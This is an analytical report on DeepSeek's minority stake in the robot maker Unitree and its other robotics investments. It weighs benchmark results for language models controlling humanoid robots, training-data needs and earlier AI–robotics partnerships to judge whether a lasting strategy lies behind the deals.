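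DeepSeek's most specific advantage is that its models are cheap to run. A model controlling a robot has to process a growing record of instructions, images and results before each decision. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a group calling itself the Joint Research Team, reports that stored input of this kind made up about 98% of the tokens (units of input and output) that GPT-6 Astra used in robot tests. DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash to lower the cost of handling such input. The model needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk space that the previous generation needed to store the same record.

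### Time, contact and the size of the model

A ten-second delay that would only annoy a chatbot's user may cause a robot to fail at its task. In a simulated kitchen, the Joint Research Team had GPT-6 Astra watch a frying egg through a robot's camera and turn off the heat when the egg had set. The model took eight seconds to decide, then had to get the robot to the control. It turned the burner off about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time the egg was charred.

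Real robots were even slower. GPT-6 Astra spent about 90% of the time reasoning when it controlled a G1, and one attempt to handle an object took more than an hour.

A smaller, specially trained model can be much faster. Lu and colleagues ran their version of Qwen on a real G1 from a remote server, and successful box-carrying runs took about a minute on average. The model's decisions took 11.5 seconds and the robot's movements took 26.8. A faster language model would have saved less time in these runs than faster cameras and motion planning, so DeepSeek's efficiency would help most with large general models that have long reasoning times.

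V4.1 Flash is awkwardly large for a robot. It has 552 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the Qwen model. It uses only 8 to 16 billion of them at any moment, which makes it quick to run, but all of them have to be stored. At one byte per parameter they would take up 552 gigabytes, whereas *Language-Forcing* (2026) ran its model for the G1 on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes. DeepSeek describes V4.1 Flash as the smallest model in its new family, so Unitree would have to run it in a data centre and rely on the network, or persuade DeepSeek to make a far smaller one.

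Physical contact is harder for a language-model developer to help with. Text can describe pushing a plug into a socket, but it doesn't record the forces or the small corrections a hand makes. GPT-6 Astra failed all 11 of its attempts to insert a plug, on three robots. It also got no direct signal of how hard it was straining the machinery. On one robot, the finger joints stalled during repeated grasps, and the hand had heated to 62°C when the attempt stopped.

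Robots may need a sense of touch for fewer tasks than expected. A roboticist who devised a set of difficult chores told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Robots from the American company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after the company trained its model on enough demonstrations. If that holds for other tasks, part of the difficulty robots have with physical contact comes from a shortage of training data.

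### Where robot training data comes from

Developers gather much of their data through teleoperation. A person, often wearing a virtual-reality headset, steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Someone then moves the object or changes the scene, and the operator repeats the task. Baptista reported that Chinese robot makers run facilities where people repeatedly guide humanoids through jobs such as folding clothes and opening doors.

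Robots need many demonstrations to learn each skill. *Language-Forcing* reports collecting 200 demonstrations for each of five G1 tasks, including carrying a box, moving a clothes rack and opening a door, and testing each task 30 times. If each of the 1,000 demonstrations lasted a minute, recording them would take nearly 17 hours of robot and operator time, not counting time spent resetting the room or repeating failed attempts. The roboticist in Scientific American also spoke of hundreds of demonstrations per task.

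Housework involves thousands of small tasks, too many to cover at that rate, but a model trained on enough of them might learn what they have in common. Lu and colleagues' results give some support for this, since training on five basic jobs improved the model's performance on tasks it had never seen.

Teleoperated demonstrations also rarely show a robot moving its camera to look behind an obstacle, a skill it needs in unfamiliar rooms. Operators usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so a model trained only on ordinary demonstrations would have few examples to imitate. The Joint Research Team noticed this gap when GPT-6 Astra had to put a flower in a vase. The model failed with one arm because the only close-up camera had no view of the vase's opening. When it had a second arm, it moved the free one until that arm's camera had a view of the opening, and then succeeded.

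Researchers are trying to rely less on teleoperation. *HuGe* (2026) uses first-person recordings of people doing tasks and, to a lesser extent, robot data. In *ATLAS* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 directs a G1 that learns a skill from one instruction and one video of a human. If such methods work well, a capable general model could partly replace large collections of robot recordings, and Unitree's ability to produce them would be worth less in a partnership.

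General models still benefit from demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 70.8% of attempts at four SIMPLE tasks without demonstrations, and in 90.8% after studying some and writing notes and code for itself. The benefit shrank as the tasks became less like the demonstrations. Unitree is well placed to record demonstrations because it builds the robots and has budgeted for collecting data, but it has not disclosed any agreement to share the recordings with DeepSeek.

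### DeepSeek's models can now see

When DeepSeek bought the stake, its flagship model, V4 Flash, handled only text. Baptista pointed out at the time that the company's vision research, including a model called VL2, was not part of its main commercial product. A language model without vision could have planned a task from a written description of the room, but another system would have had to write that description.

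That weakness lasted only a few more weeks. On 21 August DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash that accepts images, as Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026) reported. V4.1 Flash followed on 10 September with vision built in. The timing is not evidence of a robot project, because DeepSeek must have begun this work well before the Unitree deal became public and would have needed vision for its other customers.

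DeepSeek's developer instructions, *Vision*, show that the model would fit the kind of system Lu and colleagues built. The model accepts up to 600 images in one request, and the tools it calls can send images back to it. A programmer could therefore write a "walk to the table" tool that moves a G1 and returns a new photograph. Because the interface takes still pictures, it is better suited to a planner that alternates between looking and acting than to continuous control.

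An older DeepSeek project may be more useful to a robot than the ability to describe pictures. According to Baptista, a DeepSeek researcher published a paper and code in April on improving visual reasoning with points and boxes drawn on an image, but soon withdrew both without explanation. In *DeepSeek’s New Multimodal Paradigm Compresses Images 7,056×*, SuanNi describes what appears to be the same research and reports that the model matched or beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tests of counting and spatial reasoning while using much less computing power.

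Lu and colleagues found that pointing was essential. Vision-language models are poor at judging distances from a picture but fairly good at picking out the right spot in it, so their robot's model selects a point on the cup and a depth camera supplies the position in space. When they removed pointing from training and testing, success on SIMPLE fell from 51.1% to 2.8%. If DeepSeek's model is as good at pointing as SuanNi's account suggests, it would be a reasonable starting point for a robot model. However, counting objects in photographs is much easier than grasping them, and DeepSeek's model was compared with models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced.

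### What Unitree could use

Unitree's two robot models belong to a series called UnifoLM. DeepSeek could most naturally contribute to the vision-language-action model, either by supplying a vision-language model for Unitree to train on its recordings or by advising on the training.

Outside developers can program Unitree's G1, and researchers in several countries use it, so it is very useful for judging what language models can do. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models have already run on the company's hardware this way, without any shareholding.

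### Tests in new rooms

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is the broadest comparison of language models on a humanoid. The firm gave each model control of a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. For each of ten tasks, the model got five practice runs and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

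GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 runs, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 runs of four tasks, which were playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking. Every model completed every walking run. On the other six tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 runs.

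The models did worst at housework. In 90 attempts across all the models, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher and no laundry in the washing machine. The test shows that a language model can find its way around a new room and work out what to do there, but not that it can do the chores. Because the test took place in simulation, it also provides little evidence about Unitree's actual motors and hands.

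On real hardware, the Joint Research Team tried GPT-6 Astra on eight different robots without training it for any of them.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one robot arm | 2 of 4 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |
| Finding things with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Handling an object with a G1 | 2 of 3 |
| Turning and walking with a G1 | 3 of 3 |

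Three attempts are far too few to estimate a success rate for the G1, but they show that the arrangement can work. To make the robot walk, the model sent speeds to Unitree's software, which controlled the legs. So an outside language model can already use Unitree's motion control through the ordinary interface. Closer cooperation would have to offer more than that, such as faster feedback or finer control of the hands.

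Progress has been fast since those trials. The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model could tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

Playground found a similar jump across five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025. The share of tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts rose from 25% in August 2026 to 43% by late November, after rising only eight percentage points over the previous year. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, but a failure from September 2026 is already weak evidence about what language models will be able to do in 2027.

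Much of this improvement seems to have come from general progress. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces interest in GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller to its skill at 3D modeling on a computer. An OpenAI employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with impressive results after five tries. This is encouraging for DeepSeek because it suggests a developer can make its main model better at controlling robots by improving its spatial reasoning. But OpenAI has its own robotics staff and may have trained Astra on robot data.

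Two other trials come closer to testing robots in unfamiliar places. In the *HomeBody* demonstrations, a G1 in a kitchen new to the system gathered up coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer. Before starting these tasks, the robot explored the room, and GPT-6 Astra used the recordings to build a three-dimensional copy that the system consulted later. 智东西 reported in *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) that the footage was heavily sped up and that the robot took a long time. The videos show that a G1 can do these tasks with a general language model in charge, but not how reliably.

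Lu and colleagues tested their trained Qwen model on a real G1 with furniture unlike any in its training, which had contained no real images. The robot carried a box from one table to another in 13 of 20 attempts and walked around obstacles to a stool in 6 of 10. It had rubber hands with no finger control, so it could not have picked up a cup from a sink. This is the closest existing precedent for a DeepSeek–Unitree project because it combined a Chinese vision-language model with a Unitree robot and a modest amount of simulated training.

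Specialised robot models are also improving. In September, Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the American humanoid maker Figure, posted four hours of video of a robot working in 30 rented homes it had not seen before. He said Figure had done no new training for them. Figure chose the homes and tasks, and the video does not show how often the robot fails, but if the claim is broadly right, a robot maker's own model can work fairly well in unfamiliar homes.

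Unitree could therefore get a better robot model by developing its own, as Figure did, by training an open model such as Qwen, or by connecting its robots to whichever general model is best. The best general models currently come from American companies, and relying on them would be risky for a Chinese robot maker on a Pentagon list. Among Chinese developers, Alibaba's models already have published results on the G1. DeepSeek has the vision capability, training experience and low running costs to compete with them, but it would still have to train a model to control Unitree's robots.

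## Whether deals before and since August point to a lasting strategy

Four months after the share purchase, DeepSeek and Unitree had no joint results to show. Press reports from the autumn mention no jointly built robot model, order for robots, contract for training services or exchange of engineers. When Zhidongxi reviewed DeepSeek's robotics activities on 7 December, the only dealings with Unitree it reported were the August purchase and the memorandum.

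By early December, DeepSeek had also joined funding rounds at two robotics startups, had reportedly agreed to lead a round at a third, and was advertising for people who know how to train robots.

### DeepSeek and Unitree since August

Unitree published its first quarterly results as a listed company on 28 October. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue rose 70% from a year earlier to 665 million yuan, while net profit fell 17% to 113 million. The article covers Unitree's AI plans at some length but does not mention DeepSeek.

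Unitree spent 127 million yuan on research in the quarter, about three and a half times as much as a year earlier. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) points out that this is nearly as much as the company spent in the whole first half. Unitree attributes the increase mainly to robot models and the computing power to train them, but also to new staff and products. Some of this money could have gone to an outside company, but Unitree doesn't name a supplier in its explanation.

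Most of the planned spending is still to come. At the third-quarter rate, Unitree would spend about 510 million yuan a year on all its research, but its offering plan calls for an average of 674 million a year on the model project alone. Unitree had 7.35 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, according to 张 (2026), *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%*. It can therefore easily afford to hire DeepSeek if it wants to.

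Wang Xingxing's public remarks are more informative than the accounts. He told a conference on "physical AI" in October that Unitree was developing its own models and working with large-model companies in China and abroad, 胡 reports. He was more specific at an industrial fair in the autumn, but about OpenAI, not DeepSeek. According to TMTPost, he said that tests of GPT-6 on Unitree's robots had gone well and that he expected GPT-7 to ease the industry's bottleneck further in 2027.

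The memorandum's conditional preference allows this, but three months after the deal, Unitree's founder was placing his hopes in an American competitor of DeepSeek, his company's new shareholder. The memorandum seems unlikely to have much influence on which models Unitree tries.

Wang has also become more optimistic about how soon robots will be able to work in unfamiliar places. In August he said the breakthrough could take up to ten years. By late October his estimate was one to two years, or two to three, according to 张's account of remarks that the bank J.P. Morgan cited when it upgraded Unitree's shares. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two statements, which may have changed his mind. On the new estimate, the breakthrough would probably come before August 2029, when DeepSeek is allowed to sell its shares, so the lock-up fits a technical partnership better than it did in the summer.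 But the upper end of his estimate fell by seven years in two months, so the forecast is weak evidence.

Competition gives Unitree another reason not to wait for DeepSeek. IDC and SAG, two research firms, found that its Chinese rival AgiBot shipped more humanoids than Unitree in the first half of 2026, 胡 reports. In October Unitree launched a programme to incubate more than 200 partner companies, with an estimated several billion yuan of joint business over five years, according to 第一财经. Given the size of that programme, Unitree probably sees DeepSeek as one partner among many.

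Four months is a short time to train a robot model, so the silence would mean little if the two companies had only started talking in August. But it is evidence against the August reports that described a partnership already in operation.

### DeepSeek's three other robotics investments

DeepSeek had almost never invested in other companies. Liang Wenfeng reportedly once hired two people to look for strategic investments, according to 小饭桌's *梁文锋开始花钱了* (2026). They considered low-altitude aviation, smart hardware and business software, but DeepSeek invested in none of them. In mid-October, 虎嗅网's *梁文锋和Winverse之间，早就搭好了一座桥* (2026) counted two publicly known DeepSeek investments, one in Unitree and a planned one in a start-up called Winverse AI.

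Winverse is the largest of the new deals and the least certain. Bloomberg reported on 12 October, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had agreed to lead the company's seed round, its first sale of shares to outside investors. Under the reported terms, the round was worth tens of millions of dollars and valued Winverse at about $400 million including the new money (Constantin, 2026, *DeepSeek to back ex-Tencent scientist’s $400mn robot AI lab*). Meituan's investment arm, Long-Z, had also committed. The same people warned that the deal was not final and that the valuation and investors could change. DeepSeek, Long-Z and Winverse's founder did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. On 7 December, Zhidongxi still described the investment as planned.

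Bloomberg's figure is for the whole round, though some Chinese accounts attribute all of it to DeepSeek. A round of $20 million would buy 5% of a company worth $400 million, and one of $90 million would buy 22.5%. DeepSeek would share that stake with Long-Z and any other investors, but it would probably still own a far larger share of Winverse than the 0.23% it owns of Unitree. A lead investor also usually negotiates the terms and stays in close contact with the founder.

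Winverse's founder, Hu Han, led Tencent's teams for vision-language models and for robot models until July 2026. Before that, he worked at Microsoft Research Asia, where he co-developed Swin Transformer, a widely used design for neural networks that process images. When he left Tencent, he said he would work on embodied AI and world models, 虎嗅网 reports. Winverse has not announced a product.

The second start-up, Lige Wanwu (理格万物), works more directly on robots. Its founder, Yu Tao, researched reinforcement learning and then led the team that built whole-body control at LimX Dynamics, another Chinese robot maker. According to TMTPost, his new company is exploring how to combine language models with embodied AI. Investors in its first funding round, a so-called friends' round of undisclosed size, included DeepSeek and the venture firms HongShan and Monolith.

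Least is known about the third, Shanghai Wenyu Wali (温宇瓦力). It was three months old when DeepSeek was registered as a 1.2512% shareholder on 3 December. Zhidongxi could not find a working website for it. Its registered business includes AI software and the development and sale of robots, but Chinese companies tend to register a broad range of activities, so this is a poor guide to what it will make. DeepSeek's recorded contribution to the registered capital is 13,789 yuan, or about $2,000, but investors in a start-up normally pay much more than the nominal value of their shares. TechNode's *DeepSeek takes stake in Shanghai robotics startup* (2026) describes the deal as part of an angel round, a very early funding round, of undisclosed size.

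| Company | Field | DeepSeek's part | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | Robots, motion control and robot models | 0.23% for 140.8 million yuan | Completed in August |
| Winverse AI | Robot models and world models | Lead investor in a round of tens of millions of dollars | Reported in October as agreed but not final |
| Lige Wanwu | Motion control and language models | Participant, amount undisclosed | Reported as completed by early November |
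| Wenyu Wali | AI software and robots, according to its registration | 1.2512%, price undisclosed | Registered on 3 December |

### A programme or a spread of options

Both 虎嗅网 and TMTPost see a plan in these deals. In 虎嗅网's version, Unitree supplies the body, Winverse the brain, and DeepSeek the computing power and the underlying language model. TMTPost adds Lige Wanwu for motion control. DeepSeek would then be connected to every important part of a robot without having to build one.

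The investments cover those parts, but the companies would have to be willing to work together. Winverse's product would compete with the model Unitree is developing, and Lige Wanwu's might compete with Unitree's motion control. DeepSeek has far too few votes to make Unitree adopt either product. TMTPost infers the arrangement from what each company does, and concedes that the main thing to watch is how close the ties really are.

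小饭桌 argues that a seed investment lets DeepSeek learn about an unfamiliar field at low cost. If Winverse succeeds, DeepSeek will have been an early investor, and if it fails, DeepSeek will lose much less than it would have by building a team and making the mistakes itself. The article puts the cost at a thousandth of DeepSeek's latest fundraising. That is a little low, since $20 million to $90 million would be 0.13% to 0.57% of the $15.8 billion raised, but the investment is still small by comparison.

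Judging by what Liang has said, the investment looks more like a hedge than part of a grand plan. He told investors that DeepSeek would leave world models alone for now, and a few months later he agreed to back a company that intends to build them. This seems consistent with his rule, since DeepSeek's researchers stay on language models, though 虎嗅网 says he broke it. If world models turn out to matter sooner than Liang expected, he will have a stake in a company that has been working on them.

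Personal connections may explain the choice of companies as well as a strategy would. Hu wrote several papers at Microsoft with Xie Zhenda, now a DeepSeek researcher, so Liang could ask a colleague how good Hu was, 虎嗅网 notes. The investors also know one another. HongShan owns shares in Unitree and joined Lige Wanwu's round. Monolith joined the same round, put about 3 billion yuan into DeepSeek in June, and has also backed DeepSeek's competitor Moonshot, according to 都市快报's *“中国第二好”的投资人 投了DeepSeek* (2026). The article also lists Unitree among the investments of Monolith's founder, Cao Xi. DeepSeek could have accepted its own shareholder's invitation to a friends' round without having a theory of embodied AI.

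Even so, these deals change the relative likelihood of the three explanations for the Unitree purchase. No exchange rule required DeepSeek to claim a partnership with Winverse, Lige Wanwu or Wenyu Wali, and the co-investors named in the press are private firms. Policy and the placement rules therefore explain little of what DeepSeek did after August. Publicity explains even less, because a 1% stake in a company without a website attracts little attention. Quick profit is also a less likely motive for these deals than for the Unitree purchase, since most seed investments lose money and newly listed shares in Shanghai nearly always jump. The most likely explanation for all four deals together is that Liang became interested in robots and wanted to learn about them without committing DeepSeek to much.

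TMTPost's reporting supports this. It says he had been meeting one embodied AI founder after another and spending a lot of time studying the field, although he had earlier called the industry too immature. It also sees fear as part of the motive, because if general language models can take over the work of specialised robot models, a language-model developer that falls behind loses that market as well. 小饭桌 gives success rates on robot tasks of 95% for GPT-6 and 40% for DeepSeek, but such rates depend heavily on the tasks. In another set of tests that TMTPost cites, with 2,100 attempts at 42 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time, which was still better than the 40 published robot models in the comparison.

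Some evidence also suggests a financial motive. TMTPost reports that Liang took part in Unitree's offering through High-Flyer and Zhejiang Jiuzhang as well as DeepSeek, and that many people at first took it for a financial investment. DeepSeek is the only strategic investor listed, so the two fund managers must have bid alongside the other institutions, as they did for shares in the chip maker CXMT. CXMT has since invested in DeepSeek, in the round that closed in October. TMTPost calls this a deep bond between CXMT and DeepSeek, which seems too strong because hedge funds, rather than DeepSeek, bought the CXMT shares.

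### Hiring

DeepSeek could hold a stake in a start-up for years and learn almost nothing from it. Employing people who train robots is a bigger commitment, so the job advertisements may be better evidence of a lasting interest than the investments.

Zhidongxi found two job postings that mention embodied AI. One is for a researcher in multimodal understanding, which involves models that handle images and other input besides text, and its title names embodied AI as one of three areas. The other is for an engineer to plan training data for agents, and it lists embodied AI after chips, security and games. The first shows a more serious interest in robotics. According to TechNode, applicants should understand robot data, model training and robot control, and have experience with robot demonstrations, motion capture, simulation or tests on physical machines.

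Those are the skills needed to turn a DeepSeek model into a robot model. But the job also covers image processing and evaluating ordinary multimodal models, so the person hired might spend only part of their time on robots. Two vacancies are a start, but DeepSeek has not announced a robotics team.

Among DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, MiniMax has also advertised for an engineer to develop large models for embodied AI, and Moonshot is reportedly recruiting in the field, according to Zhidongxi. Neither is a strategic investor in Unitree. If several language-model developers started hiring roboticists within a few months of one another, the common cause is probably that general models have become better at controlling robots. DeepSeek might well have placed its job advertisements even if it had not invested in Unitree.

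### The larger Chinese shareholders

DeepSeek's stake in Unitree is very small compared with those of some other technology companies. In August, fnnews reported that Meituan held 9.65% and HongShan 7.12%. These figures seem to predate the offering, because 张 puts the stakes of HongShan and the other large institutions at between 3% and 7% at the end of September. If the offering diluted Meituan's stake by a tenth, Meituan would hold about 8.7%, more than 37 times as much as DeepSeek. Hanhai Information Technology, one of the largest holders, appears to be a Meituan company, though 张 describes it as a Tencent company.

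Meituan delivers food and other goods, so it has an obvious use for machines that can carry things. It has also invested in DeepSeek and committed to Winverse. Its stakes are in the same areas as DeepSeek's, and some are much larger, yet few people would conclude that Meituan is assembling a humanoid robot. Meituan is a large company that invests in promising technology close to its business, and DeepSeek may be becoming one too.

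Tencent's case shows that a company's shareholding can be only loosely tied to its research. Tencent bought into Unitree before the offering and again in the placement, and also had its own robot-model team. While Tencent was reorganising its AI research, 小饭桌 reports, an internal review concluded that the returns on multimodal understanding were becoming limited. Hu, who had led the robot-model team, left for a start-up, but Tencent kept its Unitree shares.

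Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group had already invested in Unitree during its 2025 funding round. The published tests of Alibaba's Qwen on a Unitree humanoid did not require that investment.

### Partnerships that worked and partnerships that lapsed

The closest foreign parallel to the DeepSeek deal is OpenAI's deal with the American humanoid maker Figure. In February 2024 OpenAI joined a $675 million funding round for Figure, and the two companies agreed to develop AI models for humanoids together, combining OpenAI's research with Figure's knowledge of robots. The wording was about as general as the DeepSeek memorandum's.

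Within two weeks of their agreement, in March 2024, Figure and OpenAI had a video of a Figure robot talking with a man, handing him an apple when he asked for something to eat, and explaining why. OpenAI's model processed the speech and images and selected the robot's behavior, while Figure's own networks controlled its hands. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, ended the agreement in February 2025. He said that Figure had made a breakthrough with a robot model built entirely in-house, and that a robot maker could not outsource its AI any more than its hardware. Figure presented that model, Helix, the same month, and Adcock was showing its successors in rented homes in September 2026.

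OpenAI had supplied the easiest part to replace, while Figure kept the recordings and the motion control. Unitree would be in Figure's position if DeepSeek contributed only a language model.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, brought Apptronik, a humanoid maker in Texas, a robot model that Apptronik would have struggled to get elsewhere. The two companies announced their technical agreement in December 2024, and Google invested in Apptronik two months later. By March 2025 DeepMind had adapted its Gemini Robotics model to Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. It could do this quickly because it already employed roboticists, owned robot arms and had been collecting its own demonstrations for years.

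UBTech's case points the same way as the other two, which alone were too few to establish a rule. The company did not need DeepSeek as a shareholder to run its factory humanoids on a model based on R1. In all three cases, the useful work was fitting a model to a particular robot, and whether the partnership lasted depended on who could do that work. Figure learned to do it alone, while DeepMind already could before it partnered with Apptronik.

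OpenAI's later conduct suggests that a model developer with small stakes in robot companies may expand into robotics and compete with them. It closed its first robotics team in 2021, partly because robot data was scarce. It then took stakes in several robot companies, including Figure, 1X and Physical Intelligence. In June 2026 it set up its own robotics division under Aditya Ramesh, a leading developer of its video model Sora. The division has advertised 27 jobs and expects to have a demonstration machine in 2027, TMTPost reports. If DeepSeek follows the same path, it will have used its investments to learn the business, and Unitree may have a competitor among its shareholders.
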